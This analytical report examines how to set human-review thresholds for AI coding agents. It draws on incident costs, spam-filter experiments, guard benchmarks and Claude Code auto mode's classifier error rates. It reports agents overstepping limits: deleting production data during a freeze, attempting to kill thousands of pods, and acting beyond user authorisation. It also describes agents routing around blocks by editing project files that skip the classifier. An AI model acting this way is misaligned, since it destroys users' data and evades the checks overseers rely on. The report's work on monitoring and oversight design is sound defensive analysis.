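The estimates differ because severity varies between incidents of the same type, parties disagree about whose losses count, and rare, extreme incidents dominate the average.

Deletions vary widely in severity. One command can undo some of the losses that Zhong and colleagues describe, but others include irreplaceable personal documents. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" wiped the user's home directory, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes how an agent destroyed infrastructure and backups at DataTalks.Club during a server migration. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during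 a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

Even the damage from a single incident can be disputed. The founder of PocketOS described rebuilding data from payment records, calendars and email, but the cloud provider told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). If PocketOS had kept a recent backup somewhere else, the same deletion might have set it back only a few hours. A scorer that sees only the command can't tell how easily the data could be recovered.

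The middle and high estimates describe the same outage, but the high one is 48 times larger because it includes customers' losses. Tom's Hardware notes that the missing data was essential to the customers' businesses as well as to PocketOS. A company that counts only its own staff time would use a ratio of 1,100, while a customer who wanted all losses included would argue for 52,000. Whose losses count also matters for leaked passwords and keys, since much of the damage can fall on people who never used the agent.

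The most extreme harms can be far worse than any of these deletions. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database is a 7 and a company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, is a 10. The scale only ranks harms, so the scores need not be proportional to cost, and a 10 could easily cost a thousand times as much as a 7.

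### Mean harm and typical harm

Suppose an action has probability p of doing harm, and that a harmful outcome causes loss L₁ with probability q₁, loss L₂ with probability q₂ and so on, where the q's add up to 1. The expected loss from letting it run is

p(q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …).

The part in brackets is the mean loss among harmful outcomes, and it replaces H in the rule. The formula uses the mean rather than the median because a company that runs the agent for years pays for the extreme cases as well as the ordinary ones.

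If 999 of 1,000 harmful actions cost $285 each and the other costs an invented $10 million, the median cost is $285 but the mean is $10,285. With a $2 review, the median gives a cost ratio of about 140 and a threshold of 0.7%, while the mean gives a ratio of about 5,100 and a threshold of 0.02%. Using the mean instead of the median therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 36, because of one case in 1,000.

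The ratio depends as much on how often the extreme loss occurs as on its size. If the $10 million loss happened once in 10,000 harmful actions instead, the mean would be about $1,285 and the ratio about 640. Two parties could therefore agree about every loss either had seen and still arrive at ratios that differ by a factor of eight.

The cost of running coding agents is easier to measure and shows a similar gap. *TraceLab* (2026) priced the language-model use in real coding sessions and found a mean of $9.70 per session against a median of $0.61. One session in a hundred cost $178 or more. A budget based on the median would cover only about a sixteenth of the total cost. We can't infer from session costs whether harm costs are more or less skewed.

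If the risk score includes relative severity, the score itself averages over possible outcomes. The expected severity of deleting a database must then include the small chance that no usable backup exists. Parties who disagree about that chance therefore disagree about relative severity, and no single threshold can represent that disagreement.

### What more data could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a company can check for itself. It can time its own reviewers within a week. It can also test whether its backups work, measure how long a restoration takes, and count how many customers depend on a system. If it kept records of small losses as well as large ones, it would learn how often lost work takes an hour to redo and how often it takes a week.

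How often rare extremes occur is also a factual question, but it takes a long time to answer. By Lonkar's formula, it would take about 3,000 independent harmful incidents without an extreme case to show, with 95% confidence, that extremes make up less than one in 1,000. Zhong and colleagues confirmed 158 incidents. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have an 85% chance of containing no one-in-a-thousand event, and its average cost would then look reassuringly low.

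More data would not settle other disagreements. Two parties can agree that an outage cost PocketOS's customers $100,620 and disagree about whether the company should count that money when it decides how much to spend on reviews. A contract or a court can determine what the company owes its customers, but the company may still think it should count more than it owes. There is also no factual answer to how many dollars a family's only copy of its photographs is worth.

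Of the three estimates, the middle one is 7.5 times the low one (0.9 decades), and they differ in how bad a harmful action is for the company itself. The high estimate is 48 times the middle one (1.7 decades), entirely because it includes customers. So if the assumed number of customers is about right, perfect information about the outage would still leave most of the 2.6 decades in dispute.

### What incident records leave out

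Public records miss both small and serious harms. People have little reason to report losing a file that they restored in ten seconds, so small harms are probably underrepresented, which would make the typical harm look worse than it is. Other harms go unreported because nobody notices them. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish what the user knew, 10% of users discovered the harm late and 8% never discovered it. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials. The real share of unnoticed harms is unknown because the data would not include a theft that neither the victim nor a researcher noticed.

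Companies also keep records that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and gives a few examples, such as deleted remote branches (copies of a project's code on a shared server) and attempted changes to the structure of a production database. The examples don't show how many incidents the log contains or what they cost.

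Near misses are the largest gap in the evidence for estimating the mean loss. Anthropic says its automated check blocked an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The loss was zero, so the case adds nothing to an average of realised harms, although it is direct evidence that an agent can attempt something on this scale. Anthropic describes three such blocked actions, but we can't estimate a frequency from them without knowing how many others there were or how many similar attempts got through elsewhere.

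## Experiments that vary the ratio

The cost ratios calculated from wages and outages run from about 140 to 52,000, and no experiment with AI agents covers a range that wide. The widest test comes from spam filtering, where one group ran the same filters at ratios of 1, 9 and 999. Tests with agents and language models mostly use a single ratio, or several ratios no higher than 50. To get results for other ratios, we have to recompute them from the published counts.

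### Spam filters at ratios of 1, 9 and 999

In 2000, most spam filters relied on keyword patterns that people wrote by hand. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter that learns from examples in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. It uses the words in a message to estimate the probability that the message is spam, treating each word as independent evidence, and blocks the message if the probability is high enough.

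Spam filtering has the same form as an approval gate. Blocking a message is the automatic action, and the harm is losing a legitimate one. Delivering a message sends it to a person, who deletes it if it is spam. The cost ratio R is therefore the cost of losing a legitimate message divided by the cost of deleting a piece of spam. Delivering a legitimate message costs nothing, so the filter should deliver any message whose probability of being legitimate is at least 1/(1 + R). At ratios of 1, 9 and 999, this threshold is 50%, 10% and 0.1%, so the filter blocks a message if its probability of being spam is above 50%, 90% and 99.9% respectively.

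Each ratio represents a way of using the filter. At 999, the filter deletes the messages it blocks. At 9, it returns a blocked message to the sender, who can resend it to a private address after answering a riddle. A ratio of 1 suits a recipient who doesn't mind giving senders this extra work. It also suits a filter that only marks messages as probable spam. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, describes this last case.

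The first test used 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. For the second, *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) used 618 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from one researcher's mail. The table shows results for the version of the filter that reduces words to their base form and ignores the 100 most common ones. The delivery rates and costs follow from the published figures for the share of spam caught and the share of blocked messages that were spam.

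| | Ratio 1 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mailing list:** spam caught | 83% | 78% | 63% |
| Messages delivered to the reader | 86.2% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Cost, as a multiple of having no filter | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| **Personal mail:** spam caught | 80% | 76% | 49% |
| Messages delivered to the reader | 64.4% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Cost, as a multiple of having no filter | 0.22 | 0.39 | 9.0 |

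The share of messages delivered to the reader corresponds to the review rate. As the ratio grows almost a thousandfold, this share rises by about 3 percentage points on the mailing list and 14 on the personal mail. If the scores were spread log-uniformly over six decades, it would rise by 50 points over the same range. Most messages evidently score close to 0 or 1, as in the two-cluster example. The method itself may be partly responsible, because it counts words that tend to occur together as separate pieces of evidence, which pushes the estimates towards the extremes. The researchers also chose the best number of words separately for each ratio, so the columns differ in more than the threshold.

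The cost is much less stable than the delivery rate, and at a ratio of 999 it can depend on a single message. Without a filter, the reader of the mailing list deletes all 481 pieces of spam, at a cost of 481. At 999, the filter in the table blocked no legitimate messages and let 178 pieces of spam through, so its cost was 178. One blocked legitimate message would have raised that to 1,177, more than twice the cost with no filter. Another version, which did not reduce words to their base form, caught more spam (355 pieces instead of 303) but blocked about two legitimate messages, so it cost 4.4 times as much as no filter. On the personal mail, every version blocked at least a few legitimate messages at 999, and none was better than no filter.

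Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete messages. But their test was too small to show that the filter was safe, even if it had made no mistakes. On the mailing list, the filter saves the reader 303 deletions for every 2,412 legitimate messages, so at a ratio of 999 it breaks even if it blocks one legitimate message in about 7,900. By Lonkar's formula for error-free cases, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that would take about 24,000 legitimate messages without a mistake, ten times as many as the test had.

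### A guard for coding agents

The same arithmetic explains a result in Turan's June 2026 study of guards for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a whole-number risk score from 0 to 100. The penalty for letting an action through is 5 if it needed approval and 50 if the guard should have blocked it. The penalty for escalating is 0 if the action needed approval and 1 if it was safe or should have been blocked.

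From the label counts, the average costs per action of the two extreme policies are:

- **Allow everything:** (52 × 5 + 31 × 50)/125 = 14.48
- **Escalate everything:** (42 + 31)/125 = 0.58

The first is about 25 times the second, so both miss costs would have to fall about 25-fold, to 0.2 and 2, before the two policies tied. With Anthropic's model Haiku as the scorer, the lowest-cost threshold was 0, which sends every action for human review. With the stronger Sonnet, it was 10, which let a few actions through without review.

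A threshold between the extremes could in principle beat escalating everything much sooner, but at these costs it would have to let through no action that should have been blocked. Reviewing all 42 safe actions costs 42, so clearing them saves at most 42. Letting through one action that should have been blocked costs 50 and saves one review, for a net loss of 49. If the miss cost were 40 instead of 50, a guard that cleared all the safe actions could miss one bad action and still cost less than escalating everything. With 420 safe actions in the test and the original miss cost, it could miss eight.

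The result therefore depends on the make-up of the test as well as on the costs. Dangerous actions are 66% of the set because Turan chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised or adversarial ones. If we keep the costs and the mix of dangerous actions but vary the base rate of dangerous actions, b, allowing everything costs 21.8b per action and escalating everything costs 1 − 0.63b. The two are equal at a base rate of 4.5%. At 0.1%, escalating everything costs 46 times as much as allowing everything, which reverses the result.

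The labels are also uncertain. Turan had a language model label the set again in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Even by the pragmatic labels, allowing every action would cost more than escalating every action, because the 38 dangerous ones would cost at least 190 and escalating all 125 would cost at most 125. Nobody has tested whether human reviewers would agree more or less than these simulated ones.

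Turan also reports two false-alarm rates for use in a simulation of reviewer fatigue. The guard flagged 88% of safe actions at a threshold of 10 and 26% at a threshold of 35, so 26 of the 42 safe actions scored between 10 and 34. Turan did not check whether the scores were calibrated. If they were calibrated percentages, the two thresholds would correspond to cost ratios of 10 and about 3, and a 3.5-fold change in the ratio would change the false-alarm rate by 62 percentage points. That would be a far steeper response than in either spam test, where the ratio varied a thousandfold.

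### Language models that decide when to escalate

In some systems, the language model that does the task also decides when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used five datasets of human choices to test how eight models make that decision. Four covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The fifth, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a check on the others.

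In each trial, the model received a case and a hint from a simple statistical predictor, including how often the predictor was right in similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the baseline trials, the instructions did not mention costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy and fitted a straight line. The line crosses 50% at the model's implicit threshold, the accuracy below which the model usually escalates.

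Turning round their rule of 1 − 1/R converts an implicit threshold into an implied ratio:

R = 1/(1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

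A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right, which no cost ratio justifies. Among the other six models, the implied ratios differ by a factor of about six, and neither size nor model family predicts which models have high ratios. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change its review rate a great deal without anyone discussing costs.

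The implied ratios describe behaviour and don't show that the models weigh costs. They are also hard to measure in the range that matters for the coding-agent dispute. Ratios of 100 and 10,000 correspond to accuracy thresholds of 99% and 99.99%. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 98% would halve the implied ratio, and a straight line fitted to noisy escalation rates can't resolve differences that small.

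DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the optimal threshold. They also varied how much intermediate reasoning the models produced before answering. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the lowest-cost choice at a ratio of 4.

| Model and reasoning | No cost stated | Ratio of 4 stated |
|---|---|---|
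| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the ratio improved the quality of Qwen3.5-9B's decisions by 17 percentage points with reasoning on, but made almost no difference with it off. GPT-5-mini made some use of the ratio even at its lowest reasoning setting.

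Anyone who tests a system by changing the ratio in its instructions has to count the errors that got through as well as the reviews, because a stable review rate doesn't show that the system's decisions are robust. Suppose a model ignores the stated ratio and escalates whenever its chance of being right is below 56%. Its review rate would be stable, but it would act when it had a 60% chance of being right. The expected loss would then be 0.4R, equivalent to 1.6 reviews at a ratio of 4 and 40 reviews at a ratio of 100. The two-cluster agent's review rate is also flat, but it has no regret in the disputed range.

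Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better than instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result is above 1. The training used ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. They tested the model on four datasets with three wordings of the costs. It made the right choice every time in eleven of the twelve combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It was also right every time on the film dataset, which was not used in training. But the test used the same six ratios as the training, so we don't know how the model would behave at a ratio of 1,000.

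The fine-tuned model still needs a good estimate of its accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the model usually made up an accuracy between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. At a ratio of 4, that share fell to between 48% and 68%, because the threshold there is 75%, right at the edge of the made-up estimates. The model still did well at very low or very high ratios, where the exact estimate hardly matters. A model whose estimates all fell between 75% and 85% would never escalate at ratios below 4 and would always escalate above 6.7, so its review rate would look stable at almost every ratio but go from 0 to 100% while the ratio less than doubled.

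### A content moderation system

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested escalation in content moderation at a much lower cost ratio. They estimated the review cost from moderators' pay and the error cost from the business lost when customers leave over undetected errors. The review cost was 0.64 of the error cost, giving a cost ratio of about 1.6. They state that varying the ratio does not change the methods' rankings or the trends in cost and accuracy.

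We can partly check that claim from their results for GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text labels, 150 of them wrong. Their method trains a second model to predict whether each label is correct and escalates those that look doubtful. One of the simpler alternatives escalates when the language model's two most likely answers have similar probabilities. The published accuracy scores and escalation counts imply these figures:

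| Method | Labels escalated | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | 148 + 45R |
| Gap between top two answers | 331 | 117 | 33 | 331 + 33R |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150R |

At a ratio of 1.6, the trained predictor is the cheapest of the three. It stays cheapest up to a ratio of about 15, above which the gap method is cheaper because it misses fewer errors. Above about 17, reviewing all 900 labels is cheaper than either. Below 1.4, reviewing none is cheapest. So for this model, the claim still holds if the ratio increases greatly, but not if it decreases by more than about 10%.

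This calculation keeps each method's threshold fixed. If Bachar and colleagues chose a new threshold for each ratio, the trained predictor might stay ahead over a wider range of ratios, because it is better at ranking labels by their chance of being wrong. But they searched only for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on the predicted probability of being correct. By the usual rule, these correspond to cost ratios between about 1.5 and 3.3. If the true ratio were 100, the search would stop at 0.70 and give the same review rate as a ratio of 3.3. A restricted search can therefore make the review rate look insensitive to costs.

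The cost formula also affects the results. It adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each error caught, so every caught error counts twice. This doubles the weight of errors when choosing the threshold, so a ratio of 1.6 has the effect of 3.1. Under the published formula, the trained predictor cuts the cost for GPT-4o-mini from $127 to $38. If each error counts only once, the cost falls by 7%, from the equivalent of 234 reviews to 218.

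### Coarse scores

If a scorer rounds the log-uniform scores from one in a million to 1 to the nearest power of ten, the review rate is 42% at a ratio of 900 and 58% at 1,100. The rate jumps because the higher ratio lowers the review threshold below 0.001, which adds every action with exactly that score. Without rounding, the same change in the ratio would add only 1.5 percentage points. With rounding, the rate then stays at 58% until the ratio reaches 10,000. Two parties might therefore agree on every action when their ratios differ by a factor of eight, but disagree on a sixth of the actions when their ratios are almost the same.

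Whole-number scores from 0 to 100, read as percentages, are even less suitable for the coding-agent dispute, where the thresholds are 1% and 0.01%. At any ratio above 100, the rule sends every action that scores at least 1 for review and no action that scores 0, so ratios of 200 and 52,000 give the same review rate. The two thresholds give different results only for actions that score exactly 1. Among actions that score 0, the scores don't distinguish a risk of 0.3% from a risk of one in a million.

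Raising the cost ratio past a certain point also has no effect when the score is a vote. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested another spam filter, which finds the most similar earlier messages and multiplies the number of legitimate ones by the cost ratio before taking a majority vote. With ten such messages, one legitimate message outweighs nine spam messages at any ratio above 9, so ratios of 10 and 999 lead to the same decision.

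A monitor can also give its highest score to many harmless transcripts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call the share of harmless transcripts that get this score the saturation floor, because a monitor that flags anything must have a false-alarm rate at least that high. One of their monitors gave the top score to 31% of harmless transcripts in one test, so no threshold could produce a false-alarm rate of 10%. As the cost ratio rises, the false-alarm rate of such a monitor stays at zero and then jumps to 31% or more.

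Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, ran into the same problem with fraud detectors for AI agents that make payments. Both work for Gordon AI, the company that released the detectors, and the test traffic is synthetic. They wanted to block no more than 1% of honest sessions, but so many shared the highest score that the only threshold that kept the rate below 1% would have blocked nothing. They accepted blocking 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of honest sessions in three repetitions. The share of attacks caught also rose in steps, from 26% with a review budget of 1% of honest traffic to 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

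### Combining several detectors

Many systems send an action to a person if any one of several detectors flags it. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, together produced a review rate of 47%. The rate would have been 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) if the detectors were independent, and 10% if they all flagged the same sessions. The observed rate is close to 52%, so the detectors mostly raised false alarms about different sessions.

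Combining detectors like this also makes the review rate more sensitive to the cost ratio. Suppose a higher ratio leads a company to raise the false-alarm rate of each of seven independent detectors from 1% to 10%. Each detector's rate rises by 9 percentage points, but the combined rate rises by 45, from 7% to 52%. Srivastava and Paul avoided this problem by combining the detectors' outputs into one score with a single threshold. With a budget of 10%, this flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of honest sessions in the three repetitions.

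They also varied the cost of a review from $0.10 to $5, but kept the detectors' error rates fixed. The total cost of running the system rose from 1.3 to 33 times the value of the payments it protected. This shows how expensive a fixed policy becomes, but it doesn't test how the policy should change. The median payment was $0.007, so even the cheapest review cost 14 times as much as a typical payment. Because the cost ratio is so far below 1, the review rule would not send a typical payment to a person. Srivastava and Paul reach a similar conclusion and suggest that, instead of reviewing individual payments, people review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it.

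### From test sets to live traffic

A company can't use these experiments to predict its own review rate because, as Pramod and colleagues note, benchmarks contain far more harm than real deployments do. Spam makes up 17% of the mailing-list test and 44% of the personal mail, and dangerous actions make up 66% of Turan's set. If almost all live actions are harmless, the review rate is close to the false-alarm rate and hardly depends on the share of harm caught.

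Correcting for the base rate is easy, but the harmless cases in a test are often unusual too. Of Turan's 42 safe actions, 12 are there because they look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the agent can easily download again. At a threshold of 35, the guard flagged 26% of the safe actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, almost all of them safe, would trigger about 2,600 reviews a day. If 19 out of 20 live actions were routine commands that never reached the threshold, and the rest resembled the test's safe actions, it would trigger about 130.

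The personal-mail test shows the size of this effect because Androutsopoulos and colleagues recorded what they left out. They removed 564 of the 1,182 legitimate messages because the senders had already written at least five times, reasoning that an address book would let those messages through anyway. If we put them back and assume that the address book delivers them all, raising the ratio from 1 to 999 increases the share of messages delivered by 9 percentage points instead of 14. The filter and its errors are the same in both calculations.

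Real data can be unrepresentative as well. Srivastava and Paul had records of actual payments by AI agents, but only six agents had made them, and one made 82% of the total. They based their simulated prices on a catalogue of services instead, because copying the payment records would mostly have reproduced one agent's purchases.

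## Observations of deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger sample of 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and published average ratings.

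Most averages were at the low end of the scale. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The highest average among the published examples was 6.0, for hiding code that steals access keys. Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests rather than real thefts.

Claude also judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the coding agent with 10,000 actions a day had the same share, sending every irreversible action to a person would mean 80 reviews a day. But 0.8% is not the base rate, because most emails to customers do no harm, and a mistake that someone can undo may still waste a day's work.

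### Why the risk ratings cannot set a threshold

Anthropic treats the ratings from 1 to 10 as a way to compare actions, not as absolute measurements. A 6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm, and it needn't be twice as bad as a 3, so the ratings aren't the risk scores that the review rule requires.

The effect of a dispute over the cost ratio depends on how much expected harm varies across the risk scores. If expected harm were proportional to the rating, it would vary by at most a factor of ten across all the calls, and a hundredfold dispute could cover every call. If each extra point meant ten times as much expected harm, the scale would span a factor of a billion, and the same dispute would cover only about two points of it.

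Cluster averages also hide the high ratings that a threshold has to separate out. Automated health checks had an average rating of 1.1. A cluster of 1,000 calls would have that average if 900 calls scored 1 and 100 scored 2, or if 989 scored 1 and 11 scored 10. With a threshold of 5, no calls would go to a person in the first case and 11 would in the second. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so some of the most unusual actions are probably missing.

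About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This figure doesn't measure how often people review actions, because a person can be involved in a task without approving its individual actions. It is probably too high even as a measure of involvement, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Claude Code's permission tiers

Error rates are available for one deployed gate, the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic described how auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

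- **Tier 1:** reading and searching files, and anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. These actions run without a check.
- **Tier 2:** edits to files inside the project. These also run without a check, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control.
- **Tier 3:** everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A classifier, which is itself a language model, decides whether to block these actions.

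The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about an action and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reconsiders the same evidence, reasoning step by step. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not sway the decision.

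The cost ratio has no influence on the first two tiers, because those actions run unchecked whatever a mistake would cost. In the third tier, Anthropic published error rates with and without the second stage, which gives two settings to choose between:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The miss rates come from 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

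### The ratio at which the better setting changes

Suppose that every flagged action went to a person who caught all harm. Let b be the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. In units of one review, the average cost per action is

(1 − m)b + f(1 − b) + mbR.

The first two terms add up to the review rate, and the last is the harm that the classifier misses. Compared with the full pipeline, the first stage alone catches an extra 10.4% of harmful actions and flags an extra 8.1% of harmless ones. The two settings cost the same when

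0.104bR = 0.104b + 0.081(1 − b),

which gives

R = 1 + 0.78(1 − b)/b, or about 0.78/b.

Above this ratio, the first stage alone is cheaper. The threshold is about 80 if one action in 100 is harmful, 780 if one in 1,000 is, and 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. In the one-in-1,000 case, crossing it raises the review rate from 0.5% to 8.6%, so an agent with 10,000 checked actions a day would go from about 50 daily reviews to about 860.

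A company can also review nothing or everything. The same method gives the range of ratios in which each of the four policies is cheapest:

| Base rate | Review nothing | Full pipeline | First stage alone | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | below 1.5 | 1.5–78 | 78–1,400 | above 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | below 6 | 6–780 | 780–14,000 | above 14,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | below 49 | 49–7,800 | 7,800–140,000 | above 140,000 |

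The estimates of the cost ratio based on wages and outages were 140, 1,100 and 52,000. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they lead to three different policies, with review rates of 0.5%, 8.6% and 100% respectively. At 1 in 10,000, the low and middle estimates lead to using the full pipeline, and the high one leads to using the first stage alone.

Choosing the wrong option adds little cost when the true cost ratio is near a point where the lowest-cost option changes. If the true ratio is 1,100 and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the full pipeline costs 21% more than the first stage alone, although their review rates differ by a factor of 18. But if the true ratio is 52,000, the full pipeline costs nearly nine times as much as reviewing everything.

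If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harm, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, every switch happens at a higher cost ratio, and the one at 780 moves to about 5,700.

### How far the error rates can be trusted

Auto mode doesn't normally send flagged actions to a person, although the calculation treats it as an approval gate. The classifier blocks the action and gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry rather than a human review. In the March design, a person had to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

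Some companies send flagged actions to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. The review rate was therefore about 10%, slightly above the 8.6% for the first stage alone. The engineer who built the prototype shelved it when auto mode came out.

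False alarms add up over a session, which may explain why Anthropic accepts more misses to avoid them. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. False alarms alone could produce that figure, although Vorwerck takes it as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent, harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. If the classifier used only its first stage, the chance would be 90%.

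The miss rates are less certain than the false-alarm rates because they are based on 52 actions. Nine misses out of 52 gives 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The two settings differ by only about five misses. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a difference of three would move the switch from a cost ratio of 780 to about 1,400, and a difference of eight would move it to about 530. Uncertainty about the base rate matters more, because each tenfold change in the base rate moves the switch by a factor of ten.

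The 52 actions also exclude harm that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Miss rates vary with the type of harm. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline 5.7%. With these miss rates, if 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, the switch would come at a cost ratio of about 2,100.

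Anthropic has changed the classifier since March and says it now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and looks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it. Administrators can also describe their own systems to the classifier. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks requests for the host machine's credentials until administrators name the identity that a task uses in the cloud. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks and found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after one round of changes. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a new false-alarm rate, so we can't recalculate the switch for the current version.

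### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An outside test in spring 2026 found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files in simulated systems. Each request had a clear aim, but many were vague about what the agent could act on. For example, a user might ask it to cancel a stale job when similarly named jobs had to keep running.

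The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let most of these through:

| | Actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases are accidents from ordinary work, whereas the test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also ran each request once, on one model, and used another language model to judge which actions were harmful. A person who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

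In the test, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions it checked and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so blocking actions at random would have worked about as well. The miss rate alone doesn't show this weakness. Repeated attempts at harmless commands that had been blocked inflated the second figure somewhat. The classifier has little information in these cases because it doesn't see the results of earlier actions, such as a list of who owns each job.

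When the usual command was missing, the agent often instead edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. These edits skipped the classifier because the file was inside the project, and they account for 49 of the 78 misses in the file-deletion tasks. No change in the cost ratio would send such edits to review as long as the tier exempts them. Anthropic's documentation does list some protected paths, and Claude Code doesn't automatically approve changes to them unless the user has made the mode that bypasses permissions available.

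Ji and colleagues also varied the stakes by setting half the requests in a low-impact environment and half in a high-impact one, such as a production system. The classifier blocked 11% of actions in the low-impact environment and 29% in the high-impact one. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Nobody gave the classifier a cost ratio, but the change looks like the effect of a lower threshold. Ji and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the agent's actions also differed between environments.

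Better evidence about an action's effects can help in cases where changing the review threshold can't. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had asked for and auto mode allowed. One deployed a project but also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but also dropped three tables. An alternative system, CAPER, gave its approver a report of each command's effects in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. CAPER blocked both commands, and its median decision time was 3.2 seconds.

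### Review rates in Codex and Claude Code

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a change in procedure can alter the share of actions sent for human review. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can edit and whether it can use the network, and it needs approval for any action outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Auto-review setting sends these approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person.

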